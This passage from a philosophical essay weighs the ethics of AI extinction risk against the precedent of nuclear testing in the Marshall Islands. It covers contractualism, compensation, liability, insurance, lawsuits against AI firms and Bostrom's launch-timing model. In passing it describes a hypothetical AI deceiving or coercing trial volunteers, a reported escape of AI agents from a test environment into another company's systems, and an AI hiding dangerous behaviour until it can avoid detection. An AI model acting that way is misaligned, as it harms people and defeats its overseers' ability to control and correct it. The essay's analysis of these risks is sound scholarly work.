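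The dispute about identified lives therefore matters much less for AI than for fallout. Frick and an *ex post* contractualist who discounts for probability would both count each person's complaint as a 10% risk of death. Steuwer's method of finding a hidden victim would not identify anyone, because no description separates people who are doomed from people who are safe. On Zameska's argument, people now living are like the person in front of the revolver because they certainly exist, while a fallout victim in the year 6000 is more like the possible occupant of the box.

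A defender of the AI companies could point out that global fallout was practically certain to kill somebody, whereas AI may kill nobody. Reibetanz Moreau would treat these cases differently, because she counts a victim's full complaint in advance only when someone is sure to suffer. Steuwer answers with a coin toss that will harm one of two people unless the coin lands on its edge, in which case both escape. That remote possibility can't make a wrongful gamble acceptable. A 90% chance that everybody escapes matters much more, but the complaint already reflects it, because it is a complaint against a 10% risk of death rather than certain death.

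So the difference in who can be identified does not weaken the precedent. It makes the case against AI stronger than the case against global fallout, provided the probability is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate.

### Whether numbers drop out

If only the strongest individual complaint counts, a 10% risk of death for everyone is no worse than a 10% risk for one hermit. Many people would take this as proof that the approach is mistaken, because it can't explain why extinction is worse than a single death.

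The problem gets worse when one person on the other side has a slightly stronger complaint. Suppose the only way to avoid a 5% chance of extinction is to paralyse one man's leg. On Rüger's scale, everyone's expected score is 9.5 if humanity runs the risk. Paralysing the man's leg would lower his score from 9.5 to 8, a loss of 1.5, whereas running the risk lowers everybody else's expected score by only 0.5. A strict *ex ante* contractualist would therefore have to let humanity run the risk of extinction rather than paralyse his leg.

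Scanlon lets numbers break ties, so when complaints are equally strong, we should satisfy as many as possible. That explains why it is worse to endanger everyone than to endanger the hermit. The tie-breaker doesn't apply to the leg case, because the complaints there are unequal.

Frick can say that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that the effect on people's wellbeing outweighs the man's complaint. Rüger finds this ad hoc, since an *ex post* contractualist could answer any counterexample in the same way. Francis adds that an account of wellbeing good enough to correct the theory would leave little need for it.

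Francis prefers partial aggregation, in which we add up claims but ignore any that are trivial beside the strongest competing claim. Many lost limbs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. It is harder to say whether a small risk of death counts as trivial. Suppose you can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die together. Francis thinks the New Yorkers' claims count, because each of them might lose their life. Their claims add up to 800 expected deaths, so you should protect New York. By the same reasoning, a 5% chance of extinction, with its 400 million expected deaths, easily outweighs the loss of one man's leg.

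Francis accepts the implication that enough migraines could outweigh one death when chance will pick the victim. He gives the example of in-flight entertainment systems. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems may cause between 100 and 330 deaths a year. The benefit to any passenger is trivial, yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop making them.

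Partial aggregation is the most convincing of these replies, because it keeps individual complaints without treating a threat to everyone as no worse than a threat to one person. But the argument from precedent can hold even if all of these replies fail. Its conclusion is that AI developers wrong the people they put at risk, which requires only that each of those people has a serious complaint of her own. That conclusion doesn't depend on how much worse it is to kill everyone than to kill one person, which we can't learn from the history of Rongelap.

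### Survivors' testimony

People who lived through nuclear tests could tell others what had happened to them. The Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, was at sea east of Bikini when Bravo's ash fell on its deck. The men came home two weeks later with radiation sickness, and their illness brought the fallout to the world's attention. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, and tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons. The Marshallese petition had less effect, but it was also based on what people had seen and suffered.

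Human extinction would leave no survivors whose injuries could show the public the danger. Critics of AI must persuade people with forecasts, which are easier to dismiss than a fisherman's burns from fallout. Governments also could not learn from the disaster and change course, as three of them did when they moved their nuclear tests underground.

People at risk from AI can object beforehand, unlike most victims of global fallout, who are not yet born. A smaller AI disaster would leave survivors whose testimony might sway opinion, as the fishermen's did, but a smaller disaster would not necessarily come first.

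## Compensation when no one would survive to receive it

The people of Rongelap survived Castle Bravo, so the United States could offer them money. It offered far too little, and failed compensation is one of the five features that may have made nuclear testing wrong. If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. How much that matters depends on what compensation is supposed to do.

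### What compensation is for

The obvious purpose of compensation is to repair a loss. Goodin (1991), in *Theories of compensation*, writes that it serves to right "what would otherwise count as wrongful injuries". Ideally, the wrongdoer replaces what the victim lost with something of the same kind. If that isn't possible, the wrongdoer offers something that serves a different purpose but leaves the victim as well off as they would have been without the injury.

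Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, points out that making up for a loss can leave the wrong unaddressed. When a man steals a bicycle, he wrongs the owner as well as causing a loss, and a new bicycle makes up only for the loss. So compensation also has to acknowledge the wrong. She thinks a payment can do this if it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the act. A bully who pays his victim in full after every attack expresses neither, and is only buying the right to keep attacking. *Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations* makes a related point about mass violence and historical injustice, where the most important issue is whether the people wronged have the standing to call anyone to account.

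A third purpose of compensation is to deter future wrongs. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to spend money preventing it, but only up to the amount it expects to pay.

The philosopher Robert Nozick considered a fourth purpose of compensation in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He pictured each person's rights as a boundary and asked whether others may cross it if they compensate the person inside, or may not cross it at all. He defined full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

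Driving a car puts strangers in some danger, as does almost everything else people do. If everyone had a right not to be exposed to any danger without agreeing to it, almost nothing would be allowed. In Hayenhjelm's account of Nozick, the second option avoids this problem by letting a driver go ahead if he commits beforehand to fully compensating anyone he injures.

### Why payment may not be enough

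Nozick himself saw several difficulties, one of which is fear. If anyone could break your arm for a fair price, you would be afraid even if you were certain of being paid. Nozick called this "free-floating fear", and Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, notes that by definition it persists even when victims receive full compensation. An attacker who pays his victim also does not compensate the neighbours who feared they would be next.

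Nozick also worried that compensation that leaves the victim exactly as well off as before gives all the profit to the person who crossed the boundary. If that person had asked first, the victim could have bargained for a share.

The third difficulty is that a victim may not live to be compensated. Nozick imagined people who punish suspected wrongdoers on their own authority and pay compensation if they turn out to have punished the wrong man, who might be dead by then. He said that a high enough probability of a mistake, even short of certainty, would justify stopping them beforehand.

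Hayenhjelm adds that payments made to right a wrong express regret, and nobody can sincerely regret an act they are still planning to commit. An offer made in advance can tempt people to agree to a risk, or even out the burdens among people who have already agreed, but she concludes that it can't justify imposing the risk on people who haven't agreed.

Endörfer is more optimistic about compensation, at least for injuries that money can make up for. He takes the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. Ten million people live under the flight paths and get nothing from air travel. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit, so about ten will be. Endörfer argues that imposing this risk can be justified to everyone, including Jeb, if each victim receives $500,000, which he assumes fully makes up for the injury.

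If the debris killed Jeb, no sum could compensate him. Endörfer accepts that air travel over people's homes might then have to stop, unless stopping it would cost other people something comparable to a life. But he applies this strict rule only when it is practically certain that somebody will die. Below that threshold, he lets contractualists discount the harm by its improbability. A 10% chance of extinction is below the threshold, so on his view the impossibility of compensating the dead doesn't automatically rule out the gamble. Everybody still has a complaint about the risk itself, which no promise of later payment can reduce.

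### The Marshall Islands settlement

The United States settled with the Marshall Islands in 1986 under the Compact of Free Association, which made the islands self-governing. It paid $150 million into a fund, and in return the Marshallese government gave up all claims arising from the tests, including future ones. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal began work in Majuro, the capital, in 1988.

Because it was impossible to prove that fallout had caused a particular cancer, the Tribunal didn't require claimants to do so. Anyone who had been in the islands during the testing years and later developed a disease on the Tribunal's list was entitled to a fixed sum, up to $125,000 for the most serious conditions. This meant paying some people who would have fallen ill anyway, but it avoided turning away those whose illness was caused by the fallout.

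The Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded about $96 million to some 2,000 people for illness and injury, and about $2.3 billion to the communities of four atolls for their land. Rongelap's award was more than $1 billion. Bikini's was $563 million, with $278 million for the lost use of the land, $251 million to clean it and $34 million for hardship.

The settlement set aside only $45.75 million to pay the Tribunal's awards, which was never enough to cover them, and the money was effectively gone by 2010. Altogether, the Tribunal paid about 3% of what it awarded. People with personal injury awards received about three quarters of what they were granted. For their land, the communities of Bikini and Enewetak received less than $4 million between them, and Rongelap and Utrik received nothing.

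The settlement also made direct payments to the four atolls, and the American government puts its total assistance to the Marshallese for the effects of testing at more than $600 million. But the government treats the 1986 settlement as final, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the Bikini and Enewetak claims in 2010. The Compact as renewed in 2024 provides a $700 million trust fund, part of which can help communities affected by the tests, but it does not reopen the Tribunal's awards.

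Even a full fund could not have compensated the dead. Many claimants died before they had received their whole award, and the remainder went to their heirs. Others had died before the Tribunal existed, and it made awards on their behalf. A daughter who receives such a payment may be glad of the money and the official finding, but her father is no better off, so by Nozick's definition he was never compensated. Only the heirs, the sick and the communities that had lost their islands could be compensated.

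### What extinction would remove

Compensation for a death therefore depends on who and what survives it. Extinction would remove everything it depends on:

- the victim, who can no longer receive anything;
- the heirs and the community, who could have received something in the victim's place;
- the payer, meaning the company and any government or insurer standing behind it;
- the court, or any other body that could decide what the payer owes.

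Of the losses that extinction would bring, only the death of the victims has a parallel in the Marshall Islands. There, the families and communities of the dead still existed, as did the United States and a tribunal that could determine how much it owed in dollars. Because they remained, even an unpaid award is worth something. It records what happened, and a later American government could decide to honour it or to apologise. After an extinction, nobody would be left to investigate what went wrong or learn from it.

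The absence of anyone to compensate doesn't make the case against AI worse in every respect. The United States arguably committed two wrongs in the Marshall Islands. It exposed people to fallout, and then for decades it failed to pay the compensation assessed by a tribunal that its own settlement had provided for. An AI company that caused human extinction couldn't commit the second wrong, because no one would be left to owe compensation or receive it. But it also couldn't excuse the first by promising to look after anyone it hurt, as an American official could have done in 1954, sincerely or not. The people building advanced AI can make that promise about a family like Elaine Herzberg's, but not about extinction.

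If a commitment to pay compensation can make a dangerous act permissible, as Nozick thought, then the objection to imposing the risk is stronger here, because nobody can commit to paying people when no one would survive to be paid. The lack of compensation makes no difference to those who think payment never justifies a risk.

The gamble might also succeed. Hayenhjelm distinguishes the wrong of exposing people to a danger from the wrong of harming some of them, and thinks a wrongdoer can make amends for the exposure alone. If Evan Hubinger's figure is right and humanity survives, AI companies will have put eight billion people in serious danger and could apologise and compensate them for it, though the survivors would be the people who need compensation least.

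A possible lesson is that nobody should take risks whose consequences cannot be repaired. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, considers reparability as a principle that might be strict enough to prevent large catastrophes without halting progress. If repair has to reach the victim, the principle would forbid every activity that might kill someone, including driving. If it is enough that the victim's family and society can recover, the principle would permit driving but forbid risking extinction. The second version is more plausible, and it gives weight to the losses that distinguish extinction from the worst that happened in the Marshall Islands.

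### What liability would deter

Made-up figures can illustrate the effect on deterrence. Suppose a company's next AI system has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and each life is valued at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure American regulators use. The deaths would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, so the expected loss is $80 trillion.

Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion. This is realistic, since Anthropic's planned share sale could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A court can't take more from a company than it has. If a court survived the disaster and awarded the company's entire value to the victims' estates, the company would face a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, or an expected liability of $10 billion. If no court survived, its expected liability would be zero.

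Liability fails here mostly because the harm is vastly greater than anything the company owns, not because no court would survive. Extinction would wipe out the company's value even without a court judgment, so its owners already face an expected loss of $10 billion, not counting their own lives. If they care only about money, they have the same incentive for caution whether or not a court survives, and that incentive is 8,000 times too weak. Liability would also fail against a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity and left every court working.

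The figures leave out the developers' own wish to survive, but liability is meant to protect people when a company's other motives for care are not enough.

### Paying everyone in advance

If nobody can pay after an extinction, the company could pay beforehand. Endörfer discusses a similar scheme for the people under the flight paths. Each of them gets $0.50, which is $500,000 multiplied by the one-in-a-million risk, and anyone the debris hits gets nothing more. This has the same expected value for each person as a promise of $500,000 after an injury. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, who has just lost an arm, that he has already had his fifty cents. Endörfer argues that *ex ante* contractualists have no reason to insist that Jeb get the larger sum, and he counts this against their view.

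That objection does not apply to extinction, because there would be no injured survivor whom anyone could have treated better. Compensation could only be paid in advance. If a life is valued at $1 million, compensation for a 1% risk of death is $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion for everyone. A company worth $1 trillion that gave away its entire value could pay each person $125, enough to compensate for a risk of one in 8,000.

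The main objection would remain even if the company had the money. A payment can buy someone's permission only if she can withhold it and refuse the money, but someone who returns her $10,000 will face the same risk as a neighbour who spends it. Economists might reply that she has lost nothing if she would have been content with the bargain. Hayenhjelm answers that inferring consent from a person's preferences takes away her right to decide, including her right to wait until she knows more. The sum that would leave someone indifferent to taking on the risk is also smallest for those with the least money, so the scheme would put a low value on the lives of the poor, as some of the testing states did. The same objections apply if the company offers benefits instead of cash.

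### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require AI companies to insure themselves against the harm they might do. This is attractive for ordinary accidents, because an insurer with its own money at stake will want to inspect the company's safety measures and will charge more if they are poor. Victims would also be paid something if the company went bankrupt.

The current insurance market for AI risks is very small. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay for 300 deaths at $1 million a life. In November 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing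 Raises Big Insurance Question*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also describes possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such filings routinely include even unlikely risks, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is to insure.

Insurance works by pooling separate risks. A company that insures a million houses against fire can be fairly sure that most of them won't burn in the same year. Extinction would affect every policyholder at once and leave nobody to make a claim. Because the insurer would never have to pay out, the market premium for this risk would be zero, and the insurer would have no financial reason to inspect laboratories to help prevent extinction.

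A government could get round this by setting the premium itself, which would be a tax, or by requiring more cover than any insurer would sell, which would be a ban. It would have to justify either one without relying on insurers' judgement of the risk.

### Punitive damages for smaller harms

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to charge companies for disasters that no court would survive. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the idea that an AI system capable of killing everyone may first cause less harm. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them, but the incident shows that it released a system it couldn't control, and that the outcome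 might have been far worse.

Weil would have the court add punitive damages, a sum beyond what the victims lost, to reflect the uninsurable harm that the company risked. A company that expects such damages has reason to worry about extinction, even though nobody could sue over the extinction itself.

The kind of incident Weil has in mind occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Ordinary damages would cover Hugging Face's costs, but under Weil's proposal a court could also consider how much more harm the agents might have caused.

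The company's assets again limit what damages can achieve. In the same illustration, if there is a 50% chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit before any extinction, the damages would have to be $160 trillion to make the company bear the whole expected loss of $80 trillion. The company has only $1 trillion, so its expected payment is at most half of that, or $500 billion. This is fifty times the $10 billion in the earlier calculation and would surely get any board's attention, but it would cover the full expected loss only if the chance of extinction were no more than one in 16,000.

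The main objection to Weil's proposal is that the smaller accident may never happen. An AI system trying to avoid detection would have reason to behave well until it no longer needed to, and a more dangerous system might be better at this. Punitive damages would then deter companies from releasing clumsy systems but not the most dangerous ones. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of extinction, on which experts disagree widely, and American judges usually limit punitive damages to a small multiple of the victim's actual loss. Even so, Weil's proposal does more than the others because it does not require the consent of eight billion people, and it makes companies pay for the risk while people are still alive to receive the money.

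### A duty to prevent

If nobody can repair the harm, the only option is to prevent it. Nozick, who favored a minimal state, accepted that people may sometimes stop a dangerous act before anyone is hurt. He thought they might then owe compensation to the person they stopped. For instance, someone barred from driving because of epilepsy is disadvantaged in ordinary life for the sake of other people's safety. But he didn't think anyone owed compensation to a man prevented from playing Russian roulette on strangers. A ban on developing more powerful AI seems closer to the Russian roulette case, because building superintelligence isn't part of ordinary life, though companies that had invested in good faith would no doubt disagree.

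In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. Under the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm, and they say this is now a general principle of international law. Human rights law also protects the right to life, which they read as requiring states to prevent threats to life as well as to refrain from killing. Together, these would oblige states to regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely extinction is. They note that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention don't directly address that risk.

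No harm is more irreversible than extinction, so the precautionary principle should apply here if it applies to anything. It is less clear whether the principle binds every state. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. A duty to take some precaution also doesn't settle how much is required, so a government could claim to have met it by asking companies for safety reports. The fate of the Marshallese petitions is also discouraging, because a legal duty would have strengthened the islanders' argument at the United Nations without giving them a court that could make the United States obey.

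### The suit of November 2026

American courts can order companies to stop an activity. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sought such an order by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Athrappully reports that they want the court to immediately bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best existing one. The companies could keep selling their current products.

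Their legal basis is Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. They argue that the companies' conduct is unfair because it violates the state's policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a Californian law that bars a developer from claiming in its defence that the AI acted on its own.

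A private plaintiff can't win damages under Section 17200 but can win an injunction, which suits people trying to prevent a harm that nobody could compensate. The plaintiff must still show that it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their right to sue over the risk of human extinction may therefore depend on how dealing with that risk affected the four organisations' budgets.

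This difficulty has a nuclear precedent. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling and others sued the US Secretary of Defense to stop nuclear tests. The courts dismissed *Pauling v. McElroy*, partly because the plaintiffs could not show that they faced any injury beyond the one they shared with people in general. A rule like this can leave everyone without a remedy, however serious each person's moral complaint.

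The nonprofits rely heavily on AI executives' statements. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* gives examples from the complaint, including Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's one-in-four estimate of a very bad future. These statements make it hard for the companies to claim they never saw a danger. They don't show how large the danger is, and Amodei's figure covers bad outcomes in general, not only extinction. The July break-in and other incidents are better evidence that the companies can't fully control their systems, though much weaker evidence that those systems could kill everyone.

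Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other four companies did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children. In September he made a similar demand, asking the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman replied that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it would work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

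That reply has some force against Florida, which named one company, but less against the nonprofits, which named five. Even the order the nonprofits want would not bind developers in China or anyone else outside the court's jurisdiction. In mid-November 2026, Florida's motion was still pending and the nonprofits' case had just begun.

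## Whether the exposed share in the benefits

People sometimes accept an uncompensated risk because they expect to benefit from it. A patient may agree to an operation that could kill her, and the surgeon doesn't owe her payment for the risk. The people of Rongelap had no such reason to accept the fallout from Castle Bravo, because the benefits of testing went mostly to others. This is the last of the five features that may have made the testing wrong. Advanced AI might be more like the operation, since it could bring cures and wealth to the people it endangers.

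### When a benefit justifies a risk

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people. The right can't be absolute, so Hansson looks for a rule about when it may be overridden, and improves the rule in stages.

Ordinary risk analysis allows a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh it. Hansson argues against this with the example of an explosive gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if he doesn't, so the rule requires the manager to send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him.

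One could instead require that each exposed person gain more than she risks. That protects the repairman, but it would ban cars, because a stranger's drive across Stockholm doesn't benefit the pedestrians he passes. Hansson therefore lets people impose risks on each other if everyone gains from the exchange. The risks don't have to be the same kind. You might live near a factory whose product you never use, while its customers live near another factory that makes something you do use.

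Even this criterion allows too much. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone benefits, but the benefits are divided unfairly. His final criterion, which he calls preliminary, is that a risk must belong to an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. She must gain from the system and get a fair share of what it produces.

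Contractualists similarly distinguish risking people for their own good from risking some people for the good of others. In Johann Frick's example of the million children, a doctor could tell each child that the slightly risky vaccine was the best choice for that child. If she had instead tested the vaccine on healthy prisoners who were in no danger from the virus, the same number of people might die, but she could not tell the prisoners she had done it for their sake.

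Keller and Sarin (1988) found, in *Equity in Social Risk*, that judgements of fairness depend on who gets the benefits as well as on who bears the risks. In their envy-free model, an arrangement is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's combination of risk and benefit. For example, a deep-sea diver runs a larger risk than the clerk who prepares his pay, but under this model the unequal risk is fair if neither would take the other's job at the other's wage.

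By the same test, an equal risk can be unfair. If two people each face a 10% chance of death and only one stands to make a fortune, the other has reason to envy her. Equal exposure to extinction is therefore not enough to make AI development fair. Freedom from envy is not enough either, because if everyone ran the same risk and nobody gained, nobody would have anyone to envy. Hansson's criterion rules out that case because it requires the risk to work to each person's advantage.

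### What the testing states promised

When American officials asked the people of Bikini to leave, they promised that the tests would benefit everyone. If the tests did help to prevent a third world war, as defenders of nuclear deterrence believe, the Marshallese would have gained from that along with everyone else, and the total benefits might well have outweighed the risks.

The tests would still fail Hansson's criterion, because the islanders' share was not fair. The people of Rongelap ran a roughly 15% risk of fatal cancer. Any of them would have had good reason to trade places with the average person in the world, who enjoyed the same peace at a risk of at most one in 3,600.

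The Bikinians also lost far more than they had expected when they agreed to go. They ran short of food on Rongerik, and in 1948 the Navy moved them to Kili, an island without a lagoon to fish in. President Johnson announced in 1968 that they could return to Bikini, and some families did. In 1978 the government moved those families away again because they had absorbed too much radioactive caesium from food grown there.

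Some people near the test sites profited, as in Polynesia, where the French test centre brought jobs and money. But wages can make a danger worth accepting only if the worker knows how great the danger is, and they don't compensate neighbours who are exposed to the fallout but don't have one of the jobs.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) sorts the people affected by a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can belong to several groups, and some combinations are ethically problematic. The people of Rongelap were exposed to fallout, gained little from the tests and had no say in them. An AI developer belongs to all three groups. Whether everyone else will be in a better position than the islanders depends largely on how much they benefit from AI.

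### Superintelligence as surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction by AI a serious academic subject, now argues that most people alive might gain from taking the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. A man playing roulette would be safe if he put down the gun, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence, from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom compares our position to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who can wait for it to kill her or have an operation that may kill her at once but may also give her many more years.

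If he is right, AI differs from nuclear testing in an important way, since nobody set off Castle Bravo to cure the people of Rongelap. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. This is world life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded.
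2. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.
3. The launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, so it gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years if *x* is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

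The limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If success gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67%. Even 33% is about three times the 10% that Evan Hubinger treats as a minimum.

Bostrom then asks whether it would be better to wait. Delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and each year it falls by 5% of what remains. The best launch date under his formula is then about nine years away, when the risk would still be 32%. If the risk starts at 10%, it is best to launch at once, because a year of safety work would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5% of people in the model would die during that year.

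That death rate is too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model's rate is higher because it assumes a child and a ninety-year-old are equally likely to die this year. At the actual rate, it would be worth waiting until the risk had fallen to about 12%, not 32%. This weakens the case for haste considerably, although a risk of 10% would still favour an immediate launch.

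Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his more elaborate models, the best course is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway, so the loss of all future generations doesn't count against a launch. He also sets aside the question of who would gain most, though he notes that citizens of the leading country might do better than others, and people who took part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

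He also does not call a 97% risk acceptable, and he told a reader who took the model that way in an online discussion that this would be highly misleading. The figure is only the risk above which a launch would no longer raise life expectancy. It leaves out how benefits are distributed, and that an extra year may be worth less to someone who already has many. His correction is fair, but the paper's wording encourages the misreading. Its tables list the limits as "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract suggests that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

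Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin between dying now and doubling the time they have left. He represents this reluctance with a standard curve from economics, on which each additional year adds a little less value. In the simplest model, this curve lowers the 97% limit only to about 93% and the 33% limit only to about 26%. But health economists estimated the curve's shape for lives of ordinary length, and nobody has evidence of how much people would value their 900th year.

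Bostrom rejects the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that centuries of extra life would be worth a large risk of death to the young.

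### When only some people get the benefit

In the model, everyone who survives the launch gets the full benefit. Suppose instead that a person has only a 5% chance of getting it and otherwise keeps her 40 years. The 5% is an illustrative figure. If the benefit is a life of 1,400 years, she can expect 0.05 × 1,400 + 0.95 × 40 = 108 years after a successful launch, and her limit falls from 97% to 63%. If the benefit is 20 extra years, she can expect 41 years, and her limit falls from 33% to 2.4%.

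The limits also depend on age. The table uses the same calculation to show the highest risk at which someone who would otherwise have 60, 40 or 10 years left would still gain life expectancy.

| Years left without AI | 1,400 years, certain | 1,400 years, 5% chance | 20 extra years, certain | 20 extra years, 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 53% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 40 | 97% | 63% | 33% | 2.4% |
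| 10 | 99% | 87% | 67% | 9.1% |

At a 10% risk of extinction, a developer with 40 years left who is certain to get the 20 extra years if humanity survives can expect 54 more years, a gain of 14. A farmer of the same age with a 5% chance of getting them can expect about 37, a loss of three. The launch lengthens her expected life and shortens his, though both face the same risk. Unequal benefits can therefore recreate the unfairness of nuclear testing even when the risk is equal. By Keller and Sarin's test, the farmer has reason to envy the developer, and by Hansson's, the launch isn't to his advantage.

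The pattern largely disappears if the benefit is big enough. With a benefit of 1,400 years, the farmer's life expectancy rises despite a 10% risk of extinction, even if his chance of receiving the benefit is only one in 300. Anyone who doubts that so small a chance makes up for a 10% risk of death has reason to distrust life expectancy as a measure of what people may impose on each other.

The calculation also assumes that nobody knows who will get the benefit. If everybody knows that it will go to the richest 5%, the other 95% gain nothing, and the limit for them is zero. Multiplying the benefit by 5% would hide this, because it would treat everyone as having a 5% chance of receiving it.

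Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for an early launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later one. The table supports him on age, since people with ten years left have the highest limit in every column. But the poor, who may have the most to gain from a cure for ageing, may also be the least likely to get it. His argument is therefore sound only if the poor share in the cure, a question which his paper leaves aside.

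Even the assumption that survivors without access keep what they have may be too optimistic. Some of Bostrom's readers worry that powerful people could get AI to obey them and use it to dominate everyone else. Someone who expected to live under such a regime might have reason to refuse a launch even if it carried no risk of extinction.

### Trading many lives for a few long ones

Another complaint concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills, rather than the chance that it kills everyone. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the simplest model favours an act that almost anyone would call mass murder.

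The reader who raised this complaint added that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than killing 97% of people at random. The random killing would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have children and carry on much of what people value, while extinction would leave nobody. Anyone who rejects the killing and cares even slightly about the future should therefore reject the gamble too.

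Bostrom denied that his model shows what is acceptable. He also replied that setting out to kill people may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. This distinction has some merit, because a company that builds a risky system doesn't intend anyone's death. However, "allowing" describes a government that declines to intervene better than it describes the company. The taxi driver in Häggström's story didn't intend to kill his passengers either, but he would still have wronged them by jumping the bridge.

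He also pointed out that a random killing gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which many egalitarians would object to. But using that objection to defend the gamble implies an extreme form of levelling down, in which killing everyone is better in one respect than killing almost everyone, because no one survives to be better off than the dead.

The example is just as awkward for *ex ante* contractualists. Each person has a 3% chance of a very long life either way, so these contractualists could justify the random killing to each person beforehand as being in that person's interest. This suggests that improving everyone's prospects is not enough to justify a deadly risk, though it may be necessary.

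### Children and the world continuing

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* makes a different criticism of Bostrom's calculation, that it leaves out most of what people care about. It counts the wellbeing of people now alive and largely ignores their other preferences. Häggström cares about future generations, for example, and the model leaves out that preference even though he is alive now. He thinks few ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

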